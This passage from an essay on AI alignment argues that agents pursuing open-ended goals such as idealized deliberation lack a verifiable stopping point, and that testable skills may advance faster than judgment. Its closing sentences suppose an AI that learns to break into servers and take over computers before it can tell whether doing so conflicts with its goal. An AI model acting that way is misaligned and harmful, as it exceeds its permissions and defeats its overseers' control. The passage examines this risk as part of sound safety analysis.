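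None of this applies to an open-ended goal. The Riemann and Navier–Stokes agents had a clear finishing point because a checker could confirm that they were done. An agent estimating Christiano's U can always try to improve its estimate, so it has no such point.

Yudkowsky regards the Riemann proof as an alarming sign about capabilities, because the methods behind it should work for anything people can test conclusively. But *Understanding AI* allows that such skill may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding. Either view is worrying for a goal based on idealized deliberation, because people can easily test whether an AI has broken into a server, but not whether it has correctly guessed what a simulated person would conclude after centuries of thought. If training improves testable skills fastest, an AI could learn to take over computers well before it can tell whether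 doing so conflicts with its goal.
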